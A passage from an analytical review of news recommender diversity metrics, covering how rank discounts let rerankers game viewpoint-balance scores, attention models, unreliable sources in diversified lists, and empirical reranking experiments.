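Here $R_i$ is the rank of article $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[i \in x]$ is 1 if the article belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't. This weighted share takes the place of the plain share in the divergence formula. The weight can be $1/R_i$, which comes from an accuracy measure called mean reciprocal rank, or $1/\log_2(R_i+1)$, which comes from nDCG. For a list of ten, they divide the weight as follows:

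| Position | 1/rank | 1/log₂(rank + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 22% |
| 2 | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% |
| 4 to 10 together | 37% | 53% |

The top three positions carry 63% of the weight under the first discount and 47% under the second.

RADio uses a 1/rank discount by default, which is steeper than a logarithmic discount. Vrijenhoek and colleagues argue that the steeper discount suits scrolling news sites because visitors interact with only a small fraction of the content. They consider the logarithmic discount better suited to search, where people want something in particular and are more willing to scroll. Their argument is about news sites in general, and they did not measure how far MSN News readers scrolled.

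### Three articles in ten pass as half

Suppose a publisher wants an even split between a majority and a minority view, and the reranker puts minority articles at ranks 1, 3 and 8. Under 1/rank, their weighted share is

$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{8}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10}} = \frac{1.458}{2.929} = 49.8\%$$

The square root of the list's Jensen-Shannon divergence from an even split is 0.002, compared with 0.17 if every position counts equally. No list with five articles from each side gets as close to an even split. The nearest has minority articles at ranks 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10, which gives them a weighted share of 50.5%. A list that alternates, starting with the majority, gives the minority 39% and scores 0.09 on the same measure, so the metric rates it as less balanced than either of the other lists.

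Even two minority articles would almost be enough, since ranks 1 and 2 carry 51% of the weight. The logarithmic discount is harder to exploit because it gives the articles at ranks 1, 3 and 8 40% of the weight, and any three articles at most 47%.

An optimizer can gain more by reordering the list than by replacing several articles. If the second article represents the minority, swapping it with the first adds 17 percentage points to the minority's weighted share, while replacing the last four articles with minority ones would add only 16. The swap also leaves the reranker's relevance term unchanged if that term is a plain average over the list, which ignores order. A relevance measure that depends on position would penalize moving a less relevant article up. *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), which describes a shared test for search systems, multiplies a similar divergence-based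 score by nDCG and uses the same position weights in both.

What readers see depends on their actual behavior. The next table shows the minority's share of readers' attention in the exploit list and in the alternating list with five articles from each side.

| How readers look at the list | Minority at 1, 3, 8 | Minority at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention falls as 1/rank | 50% | 39% |
| Attention falls as 1/log₂(rank + 1) | 40% | 45% |
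| They scan all ten evenly | 30% | 50% |
| They skip the first slot and scan the rest evenly | 22% | 56% |
| They leave after two items | 50% | 50% |
| Half leave after each item | 63% | 33% |
| One in ten leaves after each item | 35% | 47% |

With either list, readers who leave after two items see an even split, but only one article from each side. The weighted share would be the same with five articles from each side because the formula divides by the total weight.

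The share can be misleading even when the assumed discount is right. Suppose 1/rank is the true chance of seeing each position and readers scan from the top without skipping, so everyone sees the first article, half see the second and a third see the third. Readers of the exploit list then see an average of 1.46 minority and 1.47 majority articles. But half of them leave after the first article and see only the minority view, while the 10% who reach the end see seven majority articles out of ten. Only about 22% see equal numbers from each side.

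### The discount changes results on MIND

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested how much these choices matter on MIND. They scored recommendations with and without the 1/rank discount, and counted either the whole list or only the first 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 articles. With the discount, the scores for the neural recommender LSTUR settled after about ten articles.

The scores settle because the discount gives little weight to later positions. In a list of 20, the last ten articles carry only 19% of the weight, compared with 35% under the logarithmic discount and half with no discount. An evaluator therefore needn't worry much about the exact cutoff, but the stable scores aren't evidence that readers stop at ten. MIND also rarely offers more than 20 candidates, so the test provides little evidence about long feeds.

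The discount matters more for comparisons between systems. On fragmentation, which measures how much readers' recommendations differ, LSTUR and the list of most popular articles had similar scores without the discount. Adding it raised LSTUR's scores and left those of the popular list about the same. Vrijenhoek and colleagues see this as an advantage because the metric now separates the two methods better, but the separation is only useful if the discount's weights resemble readers' attention. Two readers who get the same ten stories in opposite orders have a fragmentation score of 0 without the discount and 0.56 with it, even if both look through the whole list and so see the same news.

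Discounts and cutoffs vary between papers. *Democratizing News Recommenders* switches the discount off to measure diversity regardless of position, and *D-RDW* scores the top 20 articles. A publisher therefore can't compare RADio scores from different papers without checking the discount and cutoff used for each.

### The same results lean left or right

Work on search and hiring shows more clearly how much the assessment of a ranking can depend on assumptions about attention. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) examined Google results for political searches. Each website had a score from -1, if only Democratic voters shared links to it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republican voters did. The researchers averaged these scores using a geometric discount, which reduces the weight by the same proportion at each successive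 rank, and varied its steepness.

Almost all the results for "medicare reform" came from sites that lean Democratic, but the top one came from a strongly conservative site. The list therefore leaned conservative if attention was assumed to fall steeply after the first results. For "obamacare continue", the list leaned conservative if readers looked far down and liberal if they concentrated on the top. Results for "financial regulation" stayed neutral under each assumption about attention. Sapiezynski and colleagues chose these three from 1,443 searches because they illustrate the point best, so they don't show how often the attention assumption reverses the measured lean. The scores also describe who shares a website's links, not the political position of an individual page.

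The researchers object to the logarithmic discount in particular. In a list of 100 results, it gives the last eight more combined weight than the first result, which they find implausible. It also has no setting that an evaluator could adjust to suit a different service. The 1/rank discount avoids the first problem but not the second.

Clicks on web searches offer some support for 1/rank. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite estimates that the first Google result receives about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%. The first result therefore gets about a third of first-page clicks, close to the 34% that 1/rank gives it. The pattern largely held when researchers reversed the order of the results, so the quality of the top results doesn't fully explain it. However, Vrijenhoek and colleagues thought the flatter discount was more suitable for tasks like web search, and a person who needs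 one answer may stop much sooner than someone browsing the news.

Some models also let the content affect how far people read. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) uses one in which a relevant result may satisfy the user, who then stops. That makes sense for search, but a news reader who enjoys the first article may instead read more, which would reverse the effect.

### Grids, carousels and small screens

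Many news apps arrange stories in a grid or carousels (rows that readers swipe sideways), and a single rank describes such a page poorly. Raj and Ekstrand (2023), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems*, summarize eye-tracking studies with conflicting results about where people look. Some found an F-shaped pattern that starts at the top left, while studies of image search found more attention in the middle. People also skip whole rows, and their attention falls more slowly than in a vertical list. The pattern varies with the task and content.

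Raj and Ekstrand tested how this affects fairness scores, using book recommendations for 5,000 users from four algorithms. They measured how much exposure the recommendations gave to male and female authors, first in a single column and then in a grid of five columns. The four algorithms' order of fairness changed under two common models of attention, the geometric discount and a cascade model in which the chance of continuing depends on the relevance of the items already seen. Lists that a reranker had optimized for fairness in a single column could also look unfair in a grid, depending on the model.

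The scores also changed with the width of the screen, even though the reranker's list stayed the same. The list with minority articles at ranks 1, 3 and 8 is laid out in two rows of five. If a smaller screen shows only the first three columns, readers see ranks 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, and half of those articles represent the minority. With two columns, they see ranks 1, 2, 6 and 7, and only one of the four does.

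Raj and Ekstrand did not test browsing models for pages with several separately ranked rows, such as carousels, because they considered the available models inadequate. A publisher who applies a 1/rank discount to a carousel page is therefore guessing how readers distribute their attention across it.

This sensitivity also occurs outside grids. In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) found that fairness metrics ranked search and book recommendation systems differently, but they couldn't tell which design choices were responsible. A later analysis in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (Raj, 2022) found that two metrics were highly sensitive to the type of position weight, and almost all were sensitive to its settings.

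### Displayed, noticed, clicked and read

A rank discount covers only one of the steps between a recommendation and a reader's understanding of an argument. An app can display an article that nobody notices. A reader can also notice a headline without clicking, or click and leave after one paragraph. MIND's logs record displays and clicks, but not whether readers noticed the articles they didn't click.

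An invented example shows how far the stages can diverge. It uses the same exploit list and assumes that attention does fall as 1/rank and that readers favor the majority view. They click 20% of the majority articles they notice and 5% of the minority ones. They finish 50% of the majority articles they open and 25% of the minority ones.

| Stage | Minority share |
|---|---|
| Displayed | 30% |
| Noticed | 50% |
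| Clicked | 20% |
| Read to the end | 11% |

An editor has to decide which of these shares should match the target. A reader who notices a headline may learn that a politician opposes a tax, but will rarely learn why. Clicks are easier to record, but to split them evenly, a reranker would have to show these readers far more minority articles than majority ones, and many readers might ignore the minority articles.

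### Estimating attention from logs

*Equity of Attention* (2018) proposes a method for sharing exposure fairly among the people or items in a ranking. It notes that position weights depend on the platform and that developers may estimate them from past clicks. A news publisher that did this would at least be using a discount based on its own readers instead of one taken from elsewhere.

Clicks alone can be a misleading measure of how much attention each position gets, because the recommender puts the articles it expects people to click at the top. Suppose the first position gets clicks from 10% of readers and the fifth from 2%. If the articles in first position are also twice as appealing, readers look at that position only 2.5 times as often as the fifth, not five times. A discount fitted to the raw clicks would be too steep, and a reranker could inflate its diversity score by putting one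 minority article at the top. Shuffling the list for a small share of visits would solve this, since each position would then hold equally appealing articles on average.

A small study can also narrow the range. In a hypothetical example from Sapiezynski and colleagues, 16 people view 27 results on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The true average is probably between 21 and 33, which implies 3% to 5% of people stop after each result. With a geometric discount in that range, the minority articles at ranks 1, 3 and 8 would get a share of 31% to 32%, and the exploit would no longer work.

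Such an estimate still averages over subscribers and casual visitors, phones and laptops, and quiet days and election nights. It can also go out of date once the publisher acts on it. Sapiezynski and colleagues warn that users may change their behavior when the ranking changes, and suggest measuring attention again after each adjustment.

### Several models, or a random order

Requiring a list to score well under several attention models makes the exploit harder. The list with minority articles at ranks 1, 3 and 8 fails this test because its minority share ranges from 22% to 63% in the earlier table. But a reranker can still exploit reading patterns that the models leave out. If it puts minority articles at ranks 1, 6, 7, 9 and 10, their share is between 44% and 53% under all seven patterns in that table. Readers who leave after five articles, a pattern the table doesn't include, see only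 one minority article.

Checking the balance after every few articles would catch this. Some fairness metrics that Raj and Ekstrand describe similarly compare the top of the list with the target at several cutoffs. A rule that each successive pair must contain one article from each side would protect readers wherever they stop, though it may force out more relevant articles. It also wouldn't help with carousels, where readers don't follow a single order.

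Randomizing the order removes the reward for strategic placement. If every article in a list of ten is equally likely to appear in every position, each gets a tenth of the attention on average, whatever the true discount. Three minority articles then count as 30%, and the recommender can raise their share only by including more of them.

Shuffling the ranking balances exposure on average over many visits, but a reader who looks at one article still sees only one side. In a test on a dating service that kept reshuffling its results, Sapiezynski and colleagues found that lists that were unfair individually could be fair in combination, and that more lists were needed when attention fell more steeply with rank. News leaves less time for this than dating profiles do, because an article at rank 10 today may be out of date tomorrow. Editors would also be unlikely to place the day's main story at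 random, so a publisher would probably have to limit the shuffling to articles of similar importance.

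## Unreliable and hyperpartisan sources in diversified lists

An article can have the right viewpoint label, appear at the top of the page and still be false. RADio's formulas contain no term for reliability, so a reranker that needs more articles expressing one viewpoint may take them from unreliable outlets as well as reliable ones. A false report can do more harm than an irrelevant article, such as a recipe in a list of political news, because the recipe only wastes a place while the false report can leave readers worse informed than if they had read nothing.

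### When the rarer position has weaker sources

Suppose a pool has 100 articles about a policy. Eighty express position A, and 10% of those are unreliable. The other 20 express position B, and 40% of those are unreliable. The table shows the result when a reranker picks articles at random within each position to meet one of the three representation targets that Vrijenhoek and colleagues defined in 2020.

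| Target | Position A | Position B | Unreliable articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective (proportional) | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Inverse | 20% | 80% | 34% |

For the inverse list, the calculation is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. Each list matches its own target exactly, so all three have a perfect divergence score of 0.

A and B can be any two positions. If their rates of unreliability were swapped, the proportional list would be 34% unreliable and the inverse list 16%, so diversifying would cut the share of unreliable articles by more than half. The harm arises only when the target promotes the position with the less reliable articles.

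Assuming that articles are drawn at random may also underestimate the share of unreliable ones. In a large pool with the same proportions, suppose each unreliable article is twice as likely to be picked as a reliable one with the same position, perhaps because its headline attracts more clicks. The unreliable shares then rise to 26%, 38% and 49%. The reranker could include far fewer unreliable articles, since an inverse list of ten needs only eight articles for position B and the original pool has 12 reliable ones, but the divergence score does not reward choosing them.

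The inverse target comes from the critical model of democracy. Vrijenhoek and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a critical recommender "should not promote hate speech or conspiracy theories", but the representation formula does not include this condition. If the software has a category for a conspiracy theory, the formula treats it like any other rare viewpoint.

Activation may worsen the problem, because the critical model also favors emotional articles. Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador (2021) note in *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation* that the Credibility Coalition lists an emotionally charged tone among its indicators for judging news articles. A reranker optimized for high activation may therefore favor a trait that fact-checkers treat as a warning sign.

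### How raters score news sources

Whether one side of a debate has weaker sources depends on who rates them. Researchers often use scores from NewsGuard, a US company whose journalists and editors rate news sources from 0 to 100. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) describes the score as the sum of points for nine criteria, all meant to be apolitical. A source gets 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, and 12.5 each for correcting errors and for handling the difference between news and opinion responsibly.

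NewsGuard counts a score of 60 or more as meeting basic standards. A source that failed only the criterion on false content would still get 78 points, although a site that keeps publishing falsehoods would probably fail other criteria too.

*Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) found that ordinary users and experts often consider a site's political alignment when they judge its reliability, while NewsGuard does not. The study suggests that rating companies may leave alignment out because appearing neutral is good for business, and argues that ignoring it could help propagandists.

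Others suspect NewsGuard of marking down conservative outlets. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) audited the company's database in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*. The Complexity Science Hub, a Vienna research institute where some of the team work, announced the main finding under the title *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*.

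Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and concluded that experts generally agree on which news sites are better. This agreement makes it less likely that one company's slant explains the scores, but it can't rule out a slant that all the raters share.

### Differences between left and right

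*Friends as Sensors* (2026) found a large gap in NewsGuard scores between the left-leaning and right-leaning outlets that users linked to on Twitter, now X. In a random sample of users, the middle half of links to left-leaning outlets had scores from 80 to 100, compared with 30 to 69.5 for right-leaning outlets. The gap was similar among well-connected users, so the study attributes it to the supply of news rather than to the people sharing it.

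*Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found that the political right on Twitter linked to less reliable sources than the left in the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, France and Italy. The researchers had no reliability ratings for the other three countries they studied, Spain, Poland and Turkey.

The pattern looks different on Bluesky, a social network where left-leaning sources predominate. *MurkySky* (2025) classified 53% of the unreliable English-language sources there as left and 17% as right, so removing unreliable sources from that pool would mostly remove left-leaning ones. Most of the reliable sources on Bluesky also lean left, so these figures don't mean that left-leaning sources are less reliable.

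Search engines also draw on different pools of sources. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+* (2025) found that right-leaning results tended to have lower NewsGuard scores, but the spread of scores differed widely between Google, Bing, Mojeek and Yandex.

These studies make the 16/25/34% example plausible for some pools, but none of them reranked articles by viewpoint and counted the unreliable ones. They also compare political leanings, not positions on a policy. A position that is rare in one publisher's pool may be common in another's, so an editor would need to measure reliability separately for each position in the pool the recommender uses.

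### Hyperpartisan and false are different problems

A hyperpartisan article argues fiercely for one side, but its facts may be correct. A false article, such as one promoting a fake cure, can be calm in tone and have no obvious political purpose. Even an unreliable outlet publishes some accurate stories, so a source's rating is not enough to determine whether a particular article is true.

Fernández and colleagues define misinformation broadly enough to include hyperpartisan content and clickbait headlines, but their experiment counted only claims that fact-checkers had labeled false. An editor who adopted the broad definition might remove the angry but accurate articles that the critical model is meant to promote.

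Unreliability and hyperpartisanship tend to occur together, but not always. On Bluesky, *MurkySky* classified 59% of reliable sources as "lean left", a moderate category, but only 3% of unreliable ones. The search-engine study, however, found sources across the whole range of NewsGuard scores for every political orientation, so a publisher can look for reliable sources on each side.

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022) measured partisanship and reliability separately. It measured a site's partisanship by how differently Democrats and Republicans shared it on Twitter, and used two lists, one of them from NewsGuard, to identify unreliable sites. Google showed strong partisans on both sides similar rates of partisan and unreliable news, but strong Republicans followed and engaged with more of it. A recommender that learns from clicks could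 therefore give some readers more unreliable articles than others, even if they all start with the same mix.

### False claims in ordinary recommenders

Fernández and colleagues tested whether recommenders spread false claims even without a diversity objective. They collected posts from 2,921 Twitter users who had each shared between one and 15 false items, counting posts, links or texts with the same content as one item. The recommenders used only data on who had shared which items, not the fact-checkers' labels.

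Real histories contained few false items, so the researchers removed items from them until a fixed share was false. When that share was 20%, matrix factorization, a common form of collaborative filtering, filled 98.4% of its top-ten places with false items. The figure was only 21.3% for a method that recommends what the most similar users have shared.

Popularity was the main cause. The false claims were among the few items that many users had in common, so they became the most popular items in the thinned data, and matrix factorization tends to favor popular items. In the method based on similar users, considering fewer similar users reduced the share of false items.

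The researchers then assumed that every user accepted the top three recommendations, retrained the recommenders and ran them again. The share of false items from the similar-users method rose from 21.3% to 35.5%. When users had instead accepted recommendations from matrix factorization, the similar-users method's share reached 76.2% in the next round, so training on a worse recommender's output can make a safer one recommend more false items.

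The 98.4% figure depends heavily on the thinning, which removed most of the other posts. With the original histories, no group of settings put false items in more than 8% of the top-ten places. All the users had shared at least one false claim about COVID-19. The researchers did not measure how accurately the recommenders predicted users' interests.

The experiment shows that a recommender can amplify false content even when it isn't made to diversify its recommendations. It also suggests that some kinds of diversity could help by making popular items less dominant. Fernández and colleagues propose taking a share of recommendations from users with different tastes, while avoiding content that clashes too sharply with the reader's views. But they also point to Twitter's earlier decision to show people popular tweets from accounts they didn't follow, which exposed them to opposing views. Critics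 said this amplified misinformation and inflammatory political rhetoric.

### Mixed audiences as a sign of reliability

*Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking* (Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that a diversity signal can improve reliability. The researchers combined the browsing histories of 6,890 Americans with NewsGuard scores for 3,765 websites. Participants rated their partisanship from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican), and the researchers measured each site's audience diversity by the variance of its visitors' ratings.

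Sites with more diverse audiences tended to be more reliable. After accounting for the audience's average partisanship, the correlation between diversity and NewsGuard scores was 0.38 when every visitor counted equally and 0.22 when visitors were weighted by page views. The number of visitors had almost no correlation with reliability (0.03), so promoting popular sites does little to help a recommender find reliable ones.

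Bhadani and colleagues then added audience diversity to a standard collaborative-filtering recommender. They tested both versions on websites that participants had visited but they had held out of the training data. The modified recommender put more trustworthy sites at the top than the standard version. Its rankings were also more trustworthy than rankings by overall popularity or by participants' own visits.

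The improvement was greatest for people who had been visiting the least trustworthy sites. It was also large for people with conservative or highly partisan news diets, for whom the standard recommender had often made things worse. Accuracy fell slightly, and the drop was statistically significant only for short lists. This matters for news apps because the first few items get most of the attention.

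Favoring outlets with diverse audiences can therefore make a list more reliable, but it does not necessarily make the list's viewpoints more diverse. Ten outlets with mixed audiences could all take the same position on a policy. Bhadani and colleagues did not measure whether the new rankings contained more viewpoints.

The signal is also too weak to judge individual outlets. A correlation of 0.38 explains only about 14% of the variation in reliability that remains after accounting for average partisanship. The link was much stronger for sites with mostly Republican visitors (regression coefficient 13.1) than for sites with mostly Democratic visitors (2.8). Weighting visitors by page views reduced the latter coefficient to 0.7, too small to distinguish from zero.

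An audience of only political moderates has a variance of 0, while one split evenly between strong Democrats and strong Republicans has the maximum variance, 9. A careful outlet whose readers mostly share its dissenting views would get a low score, even though an editor following the critical model might especially want to include it.

Bhadani and colleagues checked whether their method unfairly demoted trustworthy sites on one side of politics. They found no consistent difference between left-leaning and right-leaning sites, but this test doesn't cover minority positions outside the left-right divide. They also warn that fake accounts could imitate a mixed audience.

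### Reliability floors and small outlets

A more direct safeguard is a reliability floor, a minimum score that a source must have before the reranker can use it. In the 100-article example, a perfect floor would leave 72 articles for position A and 12 for position B. A list of ten could then meet any of the three targets using only reliable articles, but an inverse list of 20 could not, because it would need 16 articles for position B.

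The floor would also reduce position B's share of the pool from 20% to 14%. A publisher with a proportional target therefore has to decide whether to calculate it before or after removing unreliable articles.

A publisher could subtract points for low reliability instead of setting a minimum reliability score. This keeps borderline sources available, but a large enough diversity bonus can outweigh the penalty. If an unreliable article loses 0.2 points for reliability and gains 0.3 for diversity, its score still rises by 0.1, making the reranker more likely to choose it.

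The choice of cutoff can matter as much as the choice of metric. Bhadani and colleagues follow NewsGuard in treating sources that score below 60 as unreliable, while *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) applies the label "low-credibility" only to those that score 30 or lower. *Misinformation and Polarization around COVID-19 vaccines in France, Germany, and Italy* (2024) also uses a cutoff of 30 and still finds at least one low-credibility site among the 15 that Twitter users shared most in each country.

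Judging by the quartiles in *Friends as Sensors*, a minimum rating of 60 would remove between a quarter and three-quarters of the links to right-leaning outlets in the paper's random sample, but no more than a quarter of the links to left-leaning ones. If the ratings are sound, this gap reflects a real difference in quality, and a publisher that wants to keep both sides would have to find more reliable right-leaning sources rather than lower the minimum.

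A fixed cutoff can also give unstable results. In a Complexity Science Hub press release, Jana Lasser, who worked on the NewsGuard audit, says that results can swing widely as the database changes if sources are sorted into trustworthy and untrustworthy. She recommends using the full score where possible. An online summary of the *Best practices* audit lists Breitbart and the German tabloid Bild as high-volume sources with scores close to 60, so a small change in either score could reclassify many articles.

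The main objection to floors is that they may exclude small or dissenting outlets. Four of NewsGuard's nine criteria concern transparency, and a volunteer-run site might fail some of them because it lacks staff. A site that criticizes an authoritarian government may have good reason to hide who owns it. In such cases, a low score is weak evidence that the reporting is false.

Many small outlets may have no score. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* reports that the company covers more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of online engagement with news. But these figures are weak evidence about coverage of less popular sources. In the longitudinal Bluesky study, researchers found NewsGuard scores for only 16% of the posts that contained links, although many of the other links probably didn't lead to news.

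The objection is therefore strongest against a floor that treats unrated sources as unreliable. Editors could review those sources themselves, or apply the floor only to criteria that concern false content. They could also check how many articles the floor removes from each position. The objection is much weaker when the floor excludes a site that repeatedly publishes false claims, since even the critical model doesn't require a recommender to promote conspiracy theories.

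However, having fewer unreliable articles isn't always an improvement. Fernández and colleagues argue that a change should not count as a success if it reduces misinformation overall but promotes more harmful kinds. A list with one dangerous medical claim may be worse than a list with two false stories about a celebrity.

### One newsroom or many sources

The risk is far smaller for a recommender that uses only one publisher's articles, such as those of the BBC or Ekstra Bladet. Editors have usually checked these articles, and the same standards apply whichever position an article supports. If 1% of the articles on each side were unreliable, 1% of the articles in each of the proportional, equal and inverse lists would be unreliable.

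An aggregator takes articles from publishers with different standards, and may also admit sites created to exploit its ranking. Rare viewpoints may come from only a few sources, so one low-quality source can supply much of what readers see of such a viewpoint.

A single publisher takes on some of this risk if it licenses outside articles to fill a gap in its coverage, but its editors can read those articles before adding them to the pool. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest that news organizations extend their existing quality procedures to algorithmic recommendations. This would be easier for a newsroom with 200 items a day than for a platform that accepts links from anywhere.

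## Experiments on whether reranking changes viewpoint exposure

Most of the failures described so far are hypothetical. For example, a diversity score could rise while readers encounter no more viewpoints than before. Researchers have tested diversified recommendations on news archives, in purpose-built apps and on live news sites. Whether they could detect such a failure depends on what they measured besides the score they were trying to raise.

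### Measuring viewpoints separately from the score

If a reranker uses a stance classifier to balance lists about fuel duty and researchers score the lists with the same classifier, mislabeled articles can inflate the score. The reranker selects them for their labels, and the evaluation gives credit for the same labels. In the earlier example of 1,000 articles, only 1.5 of the five articles labeled "opposed" actually opposed the policy, but this evaluation would count all five. A study with shared labels can show that a reranker does what its programmers intended, but it can't detect a Goodhart effect.

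To detect a small gain in viewpoint exposure, people would have to read lists from both systems and count the positions in them, without seeing the software's labels or knowing which system made which list. Suppose lists contain two positions on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The researchers would need about 250 lists from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.2 positions at the usual 5% significance level. A smaller study could easily miss an increase of that size.

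Few datasets support this kind of work. In *Being diverse is not enough*, Treuillier, Castagnos and colleagues (2022) analyzed the MIND news dataset as a whole and over time to criticize how researchers evaluate diversity. They argue that the impact of diverse recommendations is still poorly understood after more than 15 years of research, and call for better datasets, metrics and methods of analysis.

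### Editors and algorithms at a Dutch newspaper

*Do not blame it on the algorithm* (Möller, Trilling and colleagues, 2018), an early study, compared editors' picks with the output of different recommendation methods, none of which used a reranker. It took 1,000 articles that the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published in September 2016 and simulated which three articles, out of 21,973, each method would recommend beside each one.

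The table shows the average distance between the original article and a recommended one. Topic distance is based on a statistical model of the words in each article, and category distance is based on the newspaper's section names.

| Method | Topic distance | Category distance |
|---|---|---|
| Human editors | 91.3 | 0.10 |
| Most popular articles | 95.6 | 0.00 |
| Similar text to the current article | 94.4 | 0.29 |
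| Similar text to the reader's history | 96.2 | 0.23 |
| Collaborative filtering, current article | 90.0 | 0.21 |
| Collaborative filtering, reader's history | 116.0 | 0.37 |
| Random selection | 114.6 | 0.40 |

Möller and colleagues concluded that the algorithms mostly matched the diversity of the editors' selections, and that using readers' histories could increase topic diversity. The differences in topic distance between methods were small compared with the variation within each method (standard deviations of 55 to 68). Tone hardly differed between methods.

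The choice of metric can determine which list looks more diverse, even before any optimization. The most popular articles had a slightly greater topic distance from the original than the editors' picks did, but their category distance was zero.

The researchers say they were "explicitly not researching viewpoint diversity", partly because a single newspaper offers limited scope for studying it.

### Frame-based reranking at Blendle

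*Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* addressed the question more directly by testing a reranker designed for viewpoints. The researchers collected 214 Dutch opinion pieces on Black Lives Matter, the coronavirus, the US elections and big technology companies. They used a standard definition of a frame, which has four parts: a problem, its causes, a moral judgment and a proposed remedy.

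Three experts in news and framing helped identify where these parts usually appear in an opinion piece. Software then compared the topics of the opening paragraphs (the problem), the subjects of the middle paragraphs (the causes), the sentiment of those paragraphs (the judgment) and the subjects of any suggestions near the end (the remedy).

On all four issues, the researchers chose settings that gave the moral judgment a weight of 0.1, the lowest they allowed, and gave the other 0.9 to comparisons of what passages were about. Two articles could therefore count as very different because one blamed a hospital shortage and the other discussed schools, even if both supported the same coronavirus measures.

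The reranker raised the average diversity score from 0.55 to 0.79, while relevance fell from 0.58 to 0.27. But the score measured topics rather than viewpoints. Half of it came from broad topic categories and the other half from a topic model that the reranker also used. The researchers acknowledge this overlap, which may help explain why an earlier reranker without the topic model had scored only 0.41. They list a better viewpoint metric as future work.

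As the weight on diversity grew, the diversity score of the news lists rose, but the number of different publishers in them fell. The most frequently recommended articles appeared two to four times as often as before, and the researchers suspect that the reranker was favoring outliers. The number of publishers is only a rough guide to the range of viewpoints, since two publishers can agree and one can print both sides.

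The researchers also tried the reranker on 2,076 active users of Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator. For two weeks, half of a random split saw three recommendations chosen for relevance below selected articles, and the others saw three chosen entirely for diversity. The results were:

| Measure | Relevance only | Diversity only |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per set of three | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Clicks per recommended article | 0.11 | 0.087 |

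Only the first difference was statistically significant. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they finished or favorited the articles they opened. In an earlier experiment that the paper discusses, 15 people had to choose between a diversified and an ordinary recommendation, and about two-thirds chose the ordinary one.

These trials show how willing people are to read diversified recommendations, which matters because readers learn little of an article's argument without opening it. However, the Blendle researchers did not ask readers whether they noticed more viewpoints, which they call a notable omission. Recommendations appeared under 24 articles, 18 of them about the coronavirus, so the results largely concern one issue.

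### Fifteen frames in Denmark and Brazil

*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* used a classifier to assign each article one of 15 frames, such as "economic" or "morality". Its recommender compared a candidate article's frame with those in the reader's history. A setting of −1 favored different frames, 0 ignored frames, and 1 favored similar ones.

The researchers tested it on EB-NeRD, the Ekstra Bladet dataset, and on NPR, a Brazilian dataset. They used the same classifier labels to guide the recommendations and to score the frames, so the test can't show whether readers saw more genuine frames, let alone more positions.

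Even with shared labels, the scores did not always rise when the system diversified. Frame representation measures how far the frames in a list diverge from those in the full collection:

| Setting | NPR (Brazil) | EB-NeRD (Denmark) |
|---|---|---|
| −1, different frames | 0.498 | 0.711 |
| 0, frames ignored | 0.451 | 0.710 |
| 1, similar frames | 0.436 | 0.737 |

Representation scores were highest in Brazil when the system recommended frames that differed from those the reader already knew, but highest in Denmark when it recommended the most familiar frames. A developer who only maximized representation would have chosen opposite settings in the two countries.

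The number of new frames also depended on what people had read before. With the strongest diversification, the average Brazilian reader got 1.8 frames absent from their history, and the average Danish reader got 0.2. The Danish readers had already seen 11.8 of the 15 frames on average, compared with 3.8 for the Brazilians.

The Danish publisher's own category labels provide a check that doesn't depend on the frame classifier. At the strongest diversification setting, the lists' divergence from readers' usual categories rose from 0.707 to 0.744, so some of the frame variety came with a change of subject. The researchers warn that this could steer people away from subjects that interest them instead of showing them another side of those subjects.

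### Party labels reach their target while categories barely move

*D-RDW* reports a more controlled comparison. Its recommender walks through a network of readers and articles, going from a reader to an article they clicked, then to another reader who clicked it, and then to another article that person read. From the articles it reaches, it picks a list of 20 that meets quotas for tone and party mentions. The researchers used rerankers such as Greedy-KL to apply the same quotas to existing recommenders.

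The quotas exclude article categories by design, so the category columns show what happens to a feature that nobody is optimizing. Lower Gini values and higher ILD values mean more variety.

| Selection on EB-NeRD | Tone Gini | Party Gini | Category Gini | Category ILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTUR | 0.645 | 0.874 | 0.832 | 0.740 |
| LSTUR with Greedy-KL | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.828 | 0.754 |
| NRMS | 0.544 | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.794 |
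| NRMS with Greedy-KL | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.798 | 0.790 |
| D-RDW | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Random | 0.634 | 0.873 | 0.756 | 0.842 |

Greedy-KL reached the best possible values for tone and party, the features it targeted, whichever recommender it started from. Category variety, which it did not target, hardly changed, and got very slightly worse with NRMS. Random selection had the most varied categories of all.

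Some scores outside the quotas did rise. With Greedy-KL, LSTUR's alternative voices score rose from 0.063 to 0.104, and its representation score rose too. But these increases are weaker evidence than they look, because representation uses the same party mentions as the quotas, and both scores depend on finding people's names in the text.

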